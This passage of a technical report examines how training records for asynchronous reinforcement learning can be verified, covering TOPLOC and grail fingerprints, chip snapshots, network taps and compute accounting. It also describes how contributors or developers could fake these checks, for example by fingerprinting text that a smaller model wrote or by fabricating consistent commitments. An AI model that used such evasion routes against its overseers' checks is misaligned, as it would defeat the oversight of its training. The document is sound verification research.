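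The checks added little overhead. Computing fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. The validator can read a finished answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token, so checking is up to 100 times faster than generation. It also checked only a random sample of the submitted data, and verification usually finished within a minute. In the run with shorter answers, the first file arrived about 10 minutes after the new weights reached everyone, and a full batch of accepted answers was ready after 22 minutes. The learner was busy with the previous batch for about that long anyway.

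### How the fingerprints work

The fingerprints use a method that *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduced for checking rented AI models. The method uses the model's last *hidden state*, the list of numbers from which the model calculates the next token's probabilities. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this list has 4,096 numbers per token.

TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest values in the list, which rounding affects least, and allows small differences when they are recomputed. An ordinary hash of the list wouldn't match, because another GPU produces slightly different numbers.

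TOPLOC stores the largest hidden-state values as a polynomial to save space. Suppose the two largest values are 3 at position 1 and 7 at position 2. Both lie on the line $4x-1$, so the contributor sends only 4 and −1. The validator runs the model on the same text, finds the positions of its own largest values and evaluates the line there. TOPLOC does this with 128 values and whole-number arithmetic. A fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, whereas the full hidden states would take 262 KB.

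The values are in BF16, in which each number has an exponent (its scale) and a mantissa (its digits). The validator counts how many of the 128 exponents differ and, where they match, measures the difference between the mantissas in units of the last digit. A fingerprint passes if at most 38 exponents differ, the mean mantissa difference is at most 10 and the median is at most 8.

The table shows the exponent mismatches that Ong and colleagues measured.

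| Difference between the contributor's set-up and the validator's | Mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Software for the attention layers | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

The method made no mistakes in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after analysing errors from some of the same tests, so the result is weaker evidence about hardware they did not try. They also found a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model, and that telling them apart reliably might require the same hardware and software on both sides.

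TOPLOC adds far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof of the same calculation. For a 13-billion-parameter model, Ong and colleagues put the overhead at 0.26 milliseconds per token, compared with 986 seconds for zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system. In exchange, the validator needs the model's weights and must accept approximate matches.

### grail-v0

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a system that runs in windows of about six minutes. Contributors, validators and the learner work at the same time on different batches.

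| Window | Contributors | Validators | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Write batch 10 with the weights from the end of window 9 | Check batch 9 | Trains on batch 9, then publishes new weights |
| 11 | Write batch 11 with the weights from the end of window 10 | Check batch 10 | Trains on batch 10, then publishes new weights |

Each batch is one window old when the learner uses it and can lag by up to eight updates. The learner trains on a batch while the validators are still checking it, so false rollouts can change the weights before anyone detects them. To limit the damage, the learner takes rollouts only from contributors with a good record, and anyone whose fingerprint fails loses access for about two hours. Templar Research argues that a cheat could affect at most one window of training, which did not destabilise learning in its experiments.

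This order of events matters more for a transcript than it did for the training. A ban does not undo an update that has already used the rollouts, and every later version inherits that update's effects. The log would have to link each failed check to the update it affects. INTELLECT-2 avoided this problem by making the learner wait for accepted files.

The payment rule strongly rewards speed. A contributor's score depends on the fourth power of its share of valid rollouts, so doubling that share multiplies the score by 16. The rule is meant to stop people from splitting one machine's work among several identities. It also led to much faster generation. The default program on one A100 GPU generated about 128 rollouts per window, while the top contributor submitted more than 7,000. However, the rule also makes it more tempting to use a small, fast model.

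The fingerprint, which the project calls a grail proof, is smaller than TOPLOC's. The calculation for each token position the validator checks is as follows.

1. Take the 32 largest values in the hidden state, ignoring their signs.
2. Replace each value with a whole number $b_i$ between −15 and 15, on a logarithmic scale. Small rounding errors usually leave this number unchanged.
3. Multiply each $b_i$ by a random whole number $r_i$ between −127 and 127, which both sides derive from shared randomness, and add up the results:

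$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{32} r_i\,b_i$$

The contributor sends $s$, which takes four bytes. The validator calculates its own $s$ and accepts a difference of up to 50 for early tokens and somewhat more for later ones, because numerical errors accumulate. It checks 16 positions in an answer.

### What the 148 bits mean

Templar Research puts the security of this proof at 148 bits. The largest possible sum is $32\times15\times127=60{,}960$, so $s$ can take 121,921 values from −60,960 to 60,960. With a tolerance of 100, the validator accepts 201 of them. A cheat who guessed at all 16 positions would succeed with probability

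$$\left(\frac{201}{121{,}921}\right)^{16}\approx 2^{-148}$$

This calculation assumes that all the values are equally likely, that success at one position is independent of success at the others, and that the cheater is guessing blindly. The first assumption is wrong, because a sum of 32 positive and negative terms usually falls much closer to zero than to its extremes. Even if every $b_i$ were 15 or −15, the typical size of $s$ would be about 6,200, and a guess of zero would pass about 1.3% of the time instead of 0.16%. On that rough estimate, 16 positions give about 100 bits, which is still far too many for guessing to work.

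The third assumption matters more in practice, because a cheat would rarely need to guess. Contributors download the correct model every window, so they can calculate valid fingerprints for any text they like. The 148-bit figure doesn't cover this case. It also doesn't cover a contributor who runs last window's version, by mistake or to save time, because that version's hidden states should be close to the correct ones.

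### Later versions of grail

Miahi and Belilovsky describe a later version of the system, which trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on mathematics and one on programming. Accuracy rose by about 50 percentage points on both tasks. In this version, the learner draws from a replay buffer and never stops to wait for new data. They say that the buffer receives verified rollouts, which suggests that the check now comes before training.

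This version also keeps old weights for longer than INTELLECT-2's relays did. The system stores the last 100 sets of weight changes and at least ten full copies, which takes about 151 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. At one set per window, the 100 sets cover about ten hours.

The project's current status is unclear. In March 2026, TAO Daily's *Covenant AI TGIF #27* reported plans to support training on multi-turn tasks. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* reported that Covenant AI, the company behind grail, withdrew on 10 April from Bittensor, the network grail ran on. Value The Markets' *Covenant AI's Departure Triggers Sharp Decline in Bittensor's TAO Token* reported that the company would move its research to other platforms, but did not report what would happen to grail.

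### Which model wrote the tokens?

TOPLOC and the grail proof both show which model processed the tokens, but a different model may have sampled them. Suppose a small model answers "What is 17 × 24?" with 408 and a page of working. The contributor then runs the finished text through the correct 32-billion-parameter model once, collects the hidden states and computes the fingerprints. They are valid because the correct model did process this text. Processing finished text is much faster than generating it, so both the validator's check and the contributor's trick are quick.

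Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this. Templar Research saw it on its live network, along with a second trick in which contributors changed the first few tokens of an answer to insert the solution or a shortcut. This left the model little to work out, and its answers became much shorter.

Both projects therefore added tests of the tokens themselves. As the validator reads the answer, it computes the probability that the correct model gives each token. When a model samples its own text, most of these probabilities are close to 1. When a smaller model has written the text, INTELLECT-2's validators should find a second cluster close to 0, made up of tokens that the large model would rarely have chosen. They also check that the answer either reaches the maximum length or finishes with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 0.1, because contributors could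 otherwise save work by stopping early.

Templar Research tried several statistics and found that two worked consistently: the tenth percentile of the probabilities and, in harder cases, the median. For example, if the correct model gives 150 of an answer's 1,000 tokens a probability below 0.01, the tenth percentile falls below 0.01 even if the median hardly changes. The validator calculates the statistics once for the whole answer and once for its opening, where contributors had hidden the solutions. Answers from honest contributors sometimes fail this test, so a contributor is banned only when a large share of its sampled answers fail.

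grail-v0 also has two checks that the description of INTELLECT-2 lacks. The validator recalculates the reward, and it compares the probability that the contributor reported for each token with the one the correct checkpoint gives. The second is the test that a verifier would need for the probabilities reported by IMPALA's actors.

These tests can show that a text is implausible for a given model, but a text can pass them without having come from that model. A cheat could generate tokens with a small model and use the large one to reject the least likely, which would remove the low probabilities that the tests detect. Templar Research says it has not formally ruled out such attacks, known as speculative decoding.

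### Can the checks tell one version from the next?

To bind a rollout to a policy version, a check must distinguish successive versions of one model as well as different models. For example, it should fail when version 7 wrote an answer logged as version 8's. The tests in *TOPLOC* compare different models, prompts and number formats, but not successive versions of one model. Ong and colleagues warn that slight gradient updates are much harder to detect and would need a more sensitive method. Neither Jaghouar and colleagues nor Templar Research reports a test on successive versions. Miahi and Belilovsky write that grail's check keeps out rollouts from outdated checkpoints, but give no measurement to support this.

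They found that over 98% of a model's BF16 weights stay the same over eight updates, which is a reason for doubt. INTELLECT-2 also made eight updates between published versions, but at a tenth of the learning rate used in those measurements, so its versions probably differed even less.

The 8-bit result in *TOPLOC* also suggests this. Rounding to a common 8-bit format can shift a number by about 6%, while a BF16 weight that changes between neighbouring versions probably moves by one rounding step, which is less than 1%, and very few weights change at all. If TOPLOC can only just detect 8-bit rounding, it may well miss the update. The comparison isn't exact, because rounding errors are random and partly cancel out, while the changes in a training update serve the same goal and can affect the output more than their size suggests.

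The tolerances make the problem worse. TOPLOC has to accept up to 38 mismatches because different attention software alone can cause 28. A new policy version that added five mismatches to an ordinary 15 would pass.

The grail proof might do better. If a new version moves one of the 32 values to the next whole number, $s$ changes by the size of that value's random multiplier, which is above 50 about 60% of the time, so a single change can be enough to fail an early position. Templar Research doesn't report how often an update causes such a change. If it happened at 1% of positions, about 9% of answers written by the wrong version would fail (counting only the 60% of changes with a multiplier above 50), and a contributor who submitted hundreds of answers would soon be caught.

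A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle the matter. It would generate answers with each of a series of real checkpoints on several kinds of GPU, then check every answer against the right version and neighbouring versions. If the errors for the right version overlapped with those for its neighbours on single answers, but not on averages over a thousand answers, validators could set a limit on the average error.

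Even a more sensitive fingerprint would mainly catch mistakes and lazy contributors. A contributor who has both versions can generate an answer with version 7, run it through version 8, and submit version 8's fingerprints and probabilities. The choice of tokens is then the only evidence of which version generated the answer.

Reflection AI's divergence figures (0.000087 per token with the same weights and 0.00022 at an average lag of five versions) suggest how weak that evidence is. A validator could divide each token's probability under the right version by its probability under the wrong one and multiply the ratios. The logarithm of this product would grow by the difference between the two figures, about 0.00013 per token, so the validator would need about 52,000 tokens on average before the evidence favoured the right version by 1,000 to 1. For versions only one update apart, it would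 probably need at least five times as many.

Few answers are that long, but thousands of answers from one contributor add up to enough text. A validator could therefore detect that a contributor regularly used an old version, even if it couldn't tell which version wrote any particular answer.

INTELLECT-2 and grail had little need to solve this problem, because an answer from a neighbouring version does little harm to training. INTELLECT-2's checksum doesn't solve it, because the contributor's own machine compares the hashes. The check catches corrupted downloads, but a dishonest contributor can skip the download altogether.

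### Answers from several versions

In both systems, contributors generate each answer with a single version of the model, so a validator can check the whole answer against one set of weights. In a mixed-version rollout, each span of tokens has to be checked against the version that generated it. A validator that used only one version would compare part of the text with the wrong weights, and might reject an accurate log or accept a false one, depending on the tolerance.

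TOPLOC's intervals do not line up with the spans either. In rollout A from the worked update, version 8 replaced version 7 after token 40, so the second fingerprint, covering tokens 33–64, would include tokens from both versions. Starting a new fingerprint whenever the weights change would solve this and add at most one 258-byte fingerprint per change. If the actor kept its key-value cache across the change, the validator would also have to read the spans in order, as it would to recompute their probabilities.

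The grail proof checks only 16 positions, so it may miss a short span. If the validator picks positions at random, there is an 18% chance that none fall in a span that makes up a tenth of the answer. Picking some positions from every span would prevent this, but only if the log records where the spans begin and end.

Statistics for the whole answer can also miss a short span written by another model. If that span made up 5% of the tokens and the rest were normal, the tenth percentile might hardly change. To detect it, the validator would have to calculate the percentile for each span, but statistics from short spans are less reliable, so it would raise more false alarms or miss more cheating.

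Such a check would matter most for a system like INTELLECT-3, which changes weights while generating an answer. Senghaas and colleagues describe its training framework but mention no fingerprints for whole answers or for spans.

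## Do the checks hold when the developer runs the actors, the learner and the log?

The checks in INTELLECT-2 and grail work because the party that runs them also runs the learner. It knows which weights it published and when. Only the contributors have something to gain from cheating, and the party running the checks wants an accurate record because false rollouts would make its own model worse.

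In a regulatory or treaty inspection, a single developer runs the actors, the learner, the clock and the log, so the label "version 8" is only that developer's claim. Activation fingerprints add little, because the developer holds every version and can compute a valid fingerprint for any text. A published hash of version 8 does not show that any actor loaded those weights. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a developer that may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant.

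Re-running parts of the work is only a partial check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which a company records hashes while training a model for a customer. The customer then re-runs selected blocks in protected hardware and compares the results with the company's records. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer who makes all the commitments could invent a consistent set for calculations it never ran.

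The verifier therefore needs evidence the developer does not produce. Researchers have proposed taking it from the chips' memory, the traffic between machines and the total amount of computing. They designed these methods mainly for pre-training or for serving finished models, so applying them to actors and learners is this report's inference.

### Weights in a chip's memory

In Shavit's proposal, software built into each chip interrupts it at random moments, copies the weights in the chip's memory to the developer's storage and hashes the copy. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors later select chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The developer must then produce the matching weights and a training transcript that shows how they were produced. A large model occupies many chips, so each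 copy holds only part of the model.

Shavit notes that inspectors could check chips running finished models in a similar way, and an actor is doing much the same work. If an actor's snapshot matched the corresponding piece of version 8, the inspector would know that version 8 was on that chip at that moment. This evidence is sharper than an activation fingerprint. Comparing hashes requires no tolerance, so it can separate neighbouring versions even if 99% of their weights are the same. (A snapshot taken while the actor was loading new weights might match neither version.)

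The snapshots would be too sparse to cover every version of the weights. Shavit's example calculations assume one snapshot per chip every ten days, so 500 actor chips would produce about 50 snapshots a day. A learner that finished a round every 22 minutes, as INTELLECT-2's did, would publish about 65 versions a day, and about 47% of them would appear in no snapshot. With a new version every 30 seconds, more than 98% would be missing. A snapshot also does not show which answer the chip was writing.

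Random inspections would find actors more easily than learners. Suppose a run uses a fraction $q$ of the developer's chips throughout an inspection period of $T$ days, and each chip takes $f$ snapshots a day on average. In a simplified form of Shavit's formula, the number of chips to inspect for a probability $p$ of finding at least one snapshot from the run is

$$s \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\big(1-q\,(1-e^{-fT})\big)}$$

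For a run on 10% of the chips, with $f=0.1$, $T=30$ and $p=0.9$, the inspector needs to inspect 24 chips. If the run's chips are divided 4.5 to 1 between generation and training, as INTELLECT-2's computing was, learners make up 1.8% of the developer's chips, and finding one takes 133 inspections. An actor's snapshot looks like that of a chip serving customers, but if the weights differed slightly between snapshots taken on different days, that would suggest training was under way.

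### Traffic between the learner and the actors

The network witness in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design has two versions. In the stronger one, the auditor owns a device that passively copies the traffic between servers and hashes it. The developer later re-runs selected steps and shows that they produce the same traffic. In the weaker version, network cards in the developer's cluster do the hashing with signed software. The weaker version is easier to install but protects less against a well-resourced state.

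Both versions miss traffic inside a server. Matching the bytes on the network to the numbers in a calculation is also an open problem, because the layout depends on software settings and many messages contain partial sums.

The traffic that matters in an actor-learner system should be easier to interpret. The learner sends new weights to the actors, and the actors send back rollouts. A device with its own clock could time-stamp both. For example, it could sit on the link to a group of actors that each write 50 tokens per second per answer.

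| Time | Traffic on the link | What the verifier can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Version 8 starts to cross | The learner had produced version 8 by 10:00 |
| 10:02 | The last part of version 8 crosses | No actor in the group used version 8 before 10:02 |
| 10:05 | An answer arrives whose last 12,000 tokens carry the label "version 8" | The actor had at most three minutes to write them |

The actor could have written only 9,000 tokens in three minutes, so either the label or the stated speed is wrong. But the times don't rule out an older version, because version 7 was still available after 10:02 and could have written the whole answer.

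The traffic would also limit the developer's choice of when an actor changes weights. But if the traffic showed the time of the change only to within half a second, the actor could have switched at any of about 25 tokens.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a way to establish the earliest time a result could exist. The verifier supplies a fresh random value, and the developer must use it in the calculation. If the seeds for a batch of rollouts depended on a random value issued at 9:55, the developer could not have sampled the rollouts before then. If the rollouts arrived at 10:05, the developer must have sampled them by that time.

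Storing the weights would be less of a problem than storing other kinds of traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that recording everything at one tap inside a cluster would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. INTELLECT-2's weights, at 62 GB every 22 minutes, would take about six hours to fill the same drive. The verifier could keep only hashes if the developer stored the weights.

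This evidence is much weaker when the actors and the learner share machines, as in DeepSeek's system, because some of the new weights may never cross a link between servers.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, in both directions. Passive optical splitters let the developer confirm that only hashes reach the verifier. Both sides can time-stamp the hashes as they arrive, so neither has to trust the other's clock. The verifier can later ask for the original data behind any hash.

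The device is still a design, and it would not capture weights that move within a single data centre. Cankaya and colleagues leave taps on that internal traffic for future work.

### Accounting for the computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also describes *compute accounting*, in which the verifier compares the work a developer declares with the work its chips could have done. One method uses the formula

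$$\text{chip-hours explained}=\frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour}\times\text{utilisation}}$$

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. If the chips ran for much longer than the declared work explains, they may have done something else. Other methods use power meters to estimate the number of operations or to check whether the pattern of power use fits the declared work.

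Compute accounting is one of the few outside checks on answers that the developer generated but never recorded. If the actors generated forty answers for every four in the log, they did about ten times the declared work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes using accounting in the same way to support claims that a developer did not perform certain operations.

Utilisation is hard to estimate. Suppose 1,000 actor chips ran for a day, or 24,000 chip-hours, and the declared rollouts would account for 12,000 chip-hours at 30% utilisation. Either half the time went to undeclared work or the true utilisation was 15%. Both are plausible, because a GPU's output falls when it has only a few long answers left to generate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a range of below 1% to around 90% across AI workloads, and expects methods based on outside measurements to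 suit agreements that can tolerate significant error. If one answer in fifty were missing from the log, accounting would probably not reveal it.

Accounting measures the amount of work, so the verifier still has to test whether the declared work is genuine. It can re-run a random sample of updates and rollouts on a *trusted cluster*. The verifier supplies and secures the cluster's chips, while the developer supervises their use and controls what information leaves. Pre-training uses a random data order as a safeguard, but this isn't possible when the model generates the data, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking how the developer generates it.

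Snapshots and traffic records could partly replace the missing safeguard, because a re-run would have to reproduce them. For example, if the verifier repeated the update from version 7 to version 8, the result would have to be close to the weights that crossed the network at 10:00, not just to a checkpoint that the developer supplied later.

### Would this evidence be enough?

A false record would have to agree with measurements that separate devices took at times the developer could not predict. If an undeclared model wrote a large share of the rollouts, 100 chips running it for a month would take about 300 snapshots at Shavit's rate, and the developer would have to explain the chip-hours used. Shavit adds that the developer must commit to its transcript without knowing all of the verifier's tests, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps some of its detection methods secret.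 Even imperfect checks might deter a developer who cheats only when it expects to get away with it.

However, the methods record which weights were present, when data moved and how much work the chips did. None of them observes a model choosing a token. Substituting or omitting a few answers might leave all these measurements almost unchanged, and even a few can matter, as the replay experiments with a run's last batch showed.

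Much of the equipment also does not exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that developers will probably be able to get around verification based on chips, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept would take about three years, even for pre-training alone. Hardware errors could also cause mismatches without any fraud. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate from published error rates that training a 405-billion-parameter model would produce roughly 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors, which are hard to tell apart from deliberate changes.

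The checks are therefore more reliable for claims about most of a run than for claims about a particular batch. If the equipment worked as intended, a developer would find it hard to fabricate months of training or secretly generate most of the rollouts with another model. The verifier would still have to trust the developer's account of much of what happened to individual answers.

### What bandwidth limits mean for distant actors

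*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers restricting traffic instead of recording it, by dividing a data centre into groups of about 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could then serve a finished model to users but could not efficiently share gradients in a large training run.

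Scher and Thiergart's example uses a 405-billion-parameter model. In ordinary training, each group would send and receive 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds. Newer methods compress gradients and exchange them less often, so they assume that exchanges could be 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second (125 KB/s) in each direction, with a faster connection available perhaps once every 48 hours for loading models. They present these figures as an illustration rather than a finished rule.

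Asynchronous actors do not need to share gradients, and they tolerate delay. Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 sent its weights to the actors at about 590 megabits per second. The learner needed a new batch only every 22 minutes, so spreading the transfer over that time would have required only 376 megabits per second (47 MB/s), though the data would have been slightly older.

The rollouts take far less space. At 17 bits per token, a round of 4,096 answers would take about 87 MB if each answer had 10,000 tokens, the longest length that INTELLECT-2's prompts asked for.

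| Traffic | Amount | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, 405B model, ordinary training | 812 GB every 6.2 seconds | 131 GB/s |
| Gradients, 405B model, reduced communication | 8.12 GB every 620 seconds | 13.1 MB/s |
| Weights to INTELLECT-2's actors, 32B model | 62 GB every 22 minutes | 47 MB/s |
| Text into 128 chips serving the 405B model | Continuous | 85 KB/s |
| Rollouts from all of INTELLECT-2's actors | 87 MB every 22 minutes | 66 KB/s |
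| Suggested limit | | 125 KB/s |

The suggested limit would seriously disrupt a run like INTELLECT-2. Sending one version of the weights would take 5.7 days, in which the learner could otherwise complete about 376 rounds. Even if the actors loaded new weights through the fast connection every 48 hours, the learner could complete about 131 rounds between loads. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a lag of up to four rounds did not hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but they did not report tests with lags near 100. The real margin is smaller, because developers can compress weights as well as gradients.

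A looser limit, set just low enough to block ordinary gradient sharing, might not stop asynchronous training. On INTELLECT-2's schedule, sending the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model to the actors would take about 615 MB/s, roughly 1/200 of the rate needed for ordinary gradients.

The rollouts would fit under even the strict limit, and they look like ordinary use of a model, with questions going in and text coming out. An actor differs from a chip serving customers because it repeatedly receives new weights. A verifier who relied on bandwidth limits would also need to record how often each group loaded new weights, and hash the weights each time. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training but note that future agreements may need to cover inference and later stages of training.

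In one respect, a run spread over several sites would also be easier to observe than one in a single building. When the actors are in other data centres, the weights and rollouts have to cross outside links, where a device like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose could hash and time-stamp them. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list training across several sites as another open problem, because the clocks at different sites may show different times and different organisations may control the links.

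## What does it cost to limit the lag?

An inspector's job would be easier if the training itself were simpler. A rule could set a maximum lag, require a single policy version for each rollout, or make the actors and the learner take turns. The price depends on how much developers gain from working without these limits. Piché and colleagues write the speed of learning as a product,

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\Delta t}=\frac{\Delta R}{\Delta S}\times\frac{\Delta S}{\Delta t}$$

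where $R$ is the average reward, $S$ the number of answers the learner has used and $t$ the time. Old data lowers the first factor, the amount the model learns from each answer. Waiting for fresh data lowers the second, the number of answers per hour. If a limit raised learning per answer by 10% but halved the number of answers per hour, the run would learn at 55% of its former speed.

### Limits that developers already use

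Many developers cap the lag anyway, because very old data can make training unstable. Their systems differ in how they handle an answer that is too old. In the earlier example, versions 7, 8 and 9 each generated a third of an answer, which the learner uses to update version 12. The three parts have lags of 5, 4 and 3. Suppose the cap is 4.

The system in *GLM-5* (2026) logs the model versions that generated each answer and checks the oldest. In the example answer, that is version 7, which is over the limit, so the system discards the whole answer. The South Korean company Upstage considers this wasteful for long answers. Its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that records a version and a probability for every token. A token counts as fresh if its lag is within the cap. The learner accepts an answer only if a large enough share of its tokens is fresh, and it leaves the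 other tokens out of the update. Two thirds of the example answer is fresh, so the learner would train on the last two parts if the required share were 50%, but reject the answer if it were 80%. Upstage does not give the values it used for its 250-billion-parameter model.

Motif Technologies set a much tighter limit for the specialist models behind its 314-billion-parameter model. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a system that labels each rollout with the version of the weights that generated it and the update it is meant for. The system discards rollouts more than one update old, and the learner waits if the right batch isn't ready. But the actors also load new weights partway through a rollout and keep the old key-value cache. *Motif 3* doesn't explain which version such a rollout is labeled with. If it is the newest, the first tokens could be older than the limit allows.

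The system in *DORA*, from the Chinese company Meituan, assigns each question to a model version before generation starts. That version writes the whole answer, and the system doesn't discard old answers. Several versions therefore run side by side, each on its own group of GPUs. They form a window of at most $K$ versions, which moves forward only when the learner has received every answer from the oldest one.

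For a verifier, a cap that makes the system wait is better than one that discards answers, because every discard needs an explanation. Discarding also changes what the model trains on. In Meituan's logs, 58.9% of answers with no lag passed, compared with 55.6% of answers with a lag of one, but the gap almost vanished when the engineers compared questions of similar difficulty. Hard questions take longer to answer, so their answers are older when they reach the learner. A rule that rejected answers for their age alone would therefore shift training towards easy questions.

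These systems already produce much of the metadata that a transcript needs. Upstage logs a reason for every failed rollout, so that it can exclude any that failed because the test environment crashed. If more than half the answers to a question are valid, the system copies some of them to restore the group to full size, and otherwise it drops the group. A developer with such logs would mainly need to add hashes, publish them on time and keep the discarded text.

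### What full synchrony costs

In a synchronous loop, one version of the model generates all the answers in a round, so a verifier needs only one set of weights to check them. The lag can still exceed zero, because developers often make several updates from one round. If they make 32, the last update uses data with a lag of 31. A rule requiring zero lag would also have to limit each round to one update.

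The main drawback of limiting the lag is idle hardware. At one point in Meituan's logs, the longest answer had 30,720 tokens and the average one 3,536. If a GPU kept a place open for each answer until the longest was complete, those places would be empty 88% of the time. In tests with a 32-billion-parameter model, Meituan's system processed 1.65 times as many tokens per second as a synchronous one on 64 GPUs, and 2.12 times as many on 128. Meituan reports that whole production runs with a model of about 500 billion parameters were two to four times as fast as synchronous ones, with no loss of quality.

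Piché and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. With in-flight weight updates on 128 GPUs, their model reached a given reward about twice as fast as one trained conventionally, in rounds of 32 updates. They chose 32 because it was the largest number that did not make the conventional method diverge, as 64 did. Learning with 32 was already slower and less stable than with 8 or 16.

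The comparison is partly an estimate. The researchers imitated the conventional method inside their own system, measured its speed on a smaller set of GPUs and calculated how fast it would have run on 128. A separate calculation, with the same maximum lag for both methods, gave in-flight updates a speed advantage of at most 1.57 times. But a rule that allowed only one update per round could slow training by more than the measured factor of two. Each update used 1,024 answers, so each of the 128 GPUs would have only eight to write, far fewer than the roughly 256 at which a GPU reaches full speed.

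Raw speed overstates the benefit of asynchronous training if the model learns less from each answer. Li and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model with different caps on the lag. The higher the cap, the more slowly the model learned during the first 400 updates, with the slowest learning at a cap of 8.

They then looked for a way to keep the speed without the old data. Their method, PACE, limits the backlog of finished answers that had been adding to the lag. It sets a target for the number of waiting answers. If the target is 150 and 200 are waiting, it aims to reject a quarter. It ranks the answers by a score,

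$$K_{\text{eff}}=K_{\text{wait}}+F\,K_{\text{gen}}$$

where $K_{\text{wait}}$ and $K_{\text{gen}}$ are the lag from waiting and from generation. The weight $F$, between 0 and 1, is small if newer weights still give the early part of the answer similar probabilities. A long answer to a hard question can therefore survive even if generation took many updates.

The table shows each method's average accuracy on six mathematics tests, at its best evaluation within 300 training steps. The multi-turn runs used a 4-billion-parameter model that could write and run code. The last column comes from runs on six GPUs.

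| Method | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% | 97 |
| Asynchronous, unfiltered | 36.3% | 29.2% | 26 |
| Asynchronous, filtered by lag alone | 39.2% | 45.8% | 27 |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% | 28 |

On single-turn mathematics, PACE matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time, so a rule requiring synchrony would have nearly doubled the GPU time needed. PACE's lead on multi-turn tasks is less certain, because the researchers evaluated the synchronous run only a quarter as often per update and so had fewer chances to record its best performance.

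PACE makes the record harder to check, though. Whether it rejects an answer depends on how many others are waiting, on the recent history of that number and on the scores of up to 512 recent groups. A verifier would need all of these to confirm that a rejection followed the rule. PACE kept data fresh with the smallest penalty in these experiments, but it adds another source of discards, and its decisions depend on the relative speeds of the machines.

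### Will developers keep the lag low anyway?

A limit on lag burdens developers little if they would avoid high lag anyway. Some evidence suggests that they would. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, sending new weights to the actors after every update in some runs and after every eight in others. In one pair of runs, the score with the longer interval rose to about 0.34 and then fell to 0.14 by update 449, while the score with the shorter interval stayed near 0.30.

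But better update rules can make old data less harmful. Yang and colleagues tightened PPO's clipping limits for the roughly 10% of tokens in each batch whose probabilities had changed most since generation. Their best version scored 35.8% on a mathematics competition test with the short interval and 34.8% with the long one. In Fu and colleagues' tests of AReaL, ordinary PPO did worse than synchronous training as the cap on lag rose, while decoupled PPO stayed close to it at moderate caps. Both PPO versions did worse with no cap.

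Developers may therefore care less about low lag as their methods improve, while verifiers will care just as much. If verifiers rely on voluntary caps, developers could drop those caps in the next generation of training software.

### One version for each rollout

Requiring each rollout to use a single model version seems less burdensome than requiring synchronous training. One checkpoint would be enough to check a whole answer, and the developer could no longer try switching versions at different points and keep the answer it preferred. If the developer also published the assigned version and the random seed before generation, as Meituan's design would allow, it would have little freedom left in sampling that answer.

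In Meituan's tests, this arrangement did not reduce throughput. *DORA* compares the system with one that pauses unfinished answers at each update and continues them with new weights. The system that kept each answer on one version of the weights processed 1.17 times as many tokens per second on 64 GPUs and 1.11 times as many on 128. It saved time by never recomputing a key-value cache. When it moved an unfinished answer to another GPU with the same version, it could move the cache too.

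That advantage might disappear against a system such as PipelineRL, which also avoids the recomputation because it keeps its old cache. Meituan's engineers built all the systems in the comparison themselves and left tests against AReaL and other public systems for future work. The model also learned somewhat more slowly with a window of three versions than with a window of one, though both runs followed the synchronous run's rewards closely over 100 training steps.

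Chikhi and colleagues reach the same result more simply, by letting each actor finish its current set of questions before it loads new weights. Their system, ASP, has two further advantages for a verifier. All the answers to a question belong to the same set, so the average reward for that question comes from one version. And the system groups and orders the questions before the run begins, so the developer could commit to the whole schedule in advance. (The schedule does not determine which version will answer which question, because that depends on when each actor becomes free.)

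The drawback is that finished answers leave empty places until the longest answer in the set is complete. In a test on recorded answers from a 32-billion-parameter model, ASP cut the average share of empty places from 32% to 22% by grouping questions by predicted length. In full training runs with a 30-billion-parameter model, the scheduling reduced the time per update from 238 to 212 seconds. Finished answers also grow older while they wait for the rest of their set.

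ASP took about 60% less time per update than another asynchronous system, verl, and 75% less than a system that alternates between generation and training. These are comparisons between entire systems, so they do not isolate the effect of finishing a set before loading weights. Chikhi and colleagues did not time ASP against a system with in-flight updates.

Agent training can also use one version per rollout, as in the system described in *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), although a batch can combine rollouts from several versions. The system in *SPO++* (2026) clears out the old version's work whenever the learner publishes a new one, and trains on the requests that finish first. That could favour quick tasks, so a verifier would want to know about the slow ones too.

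### The lag a developer sets and the lag it gets

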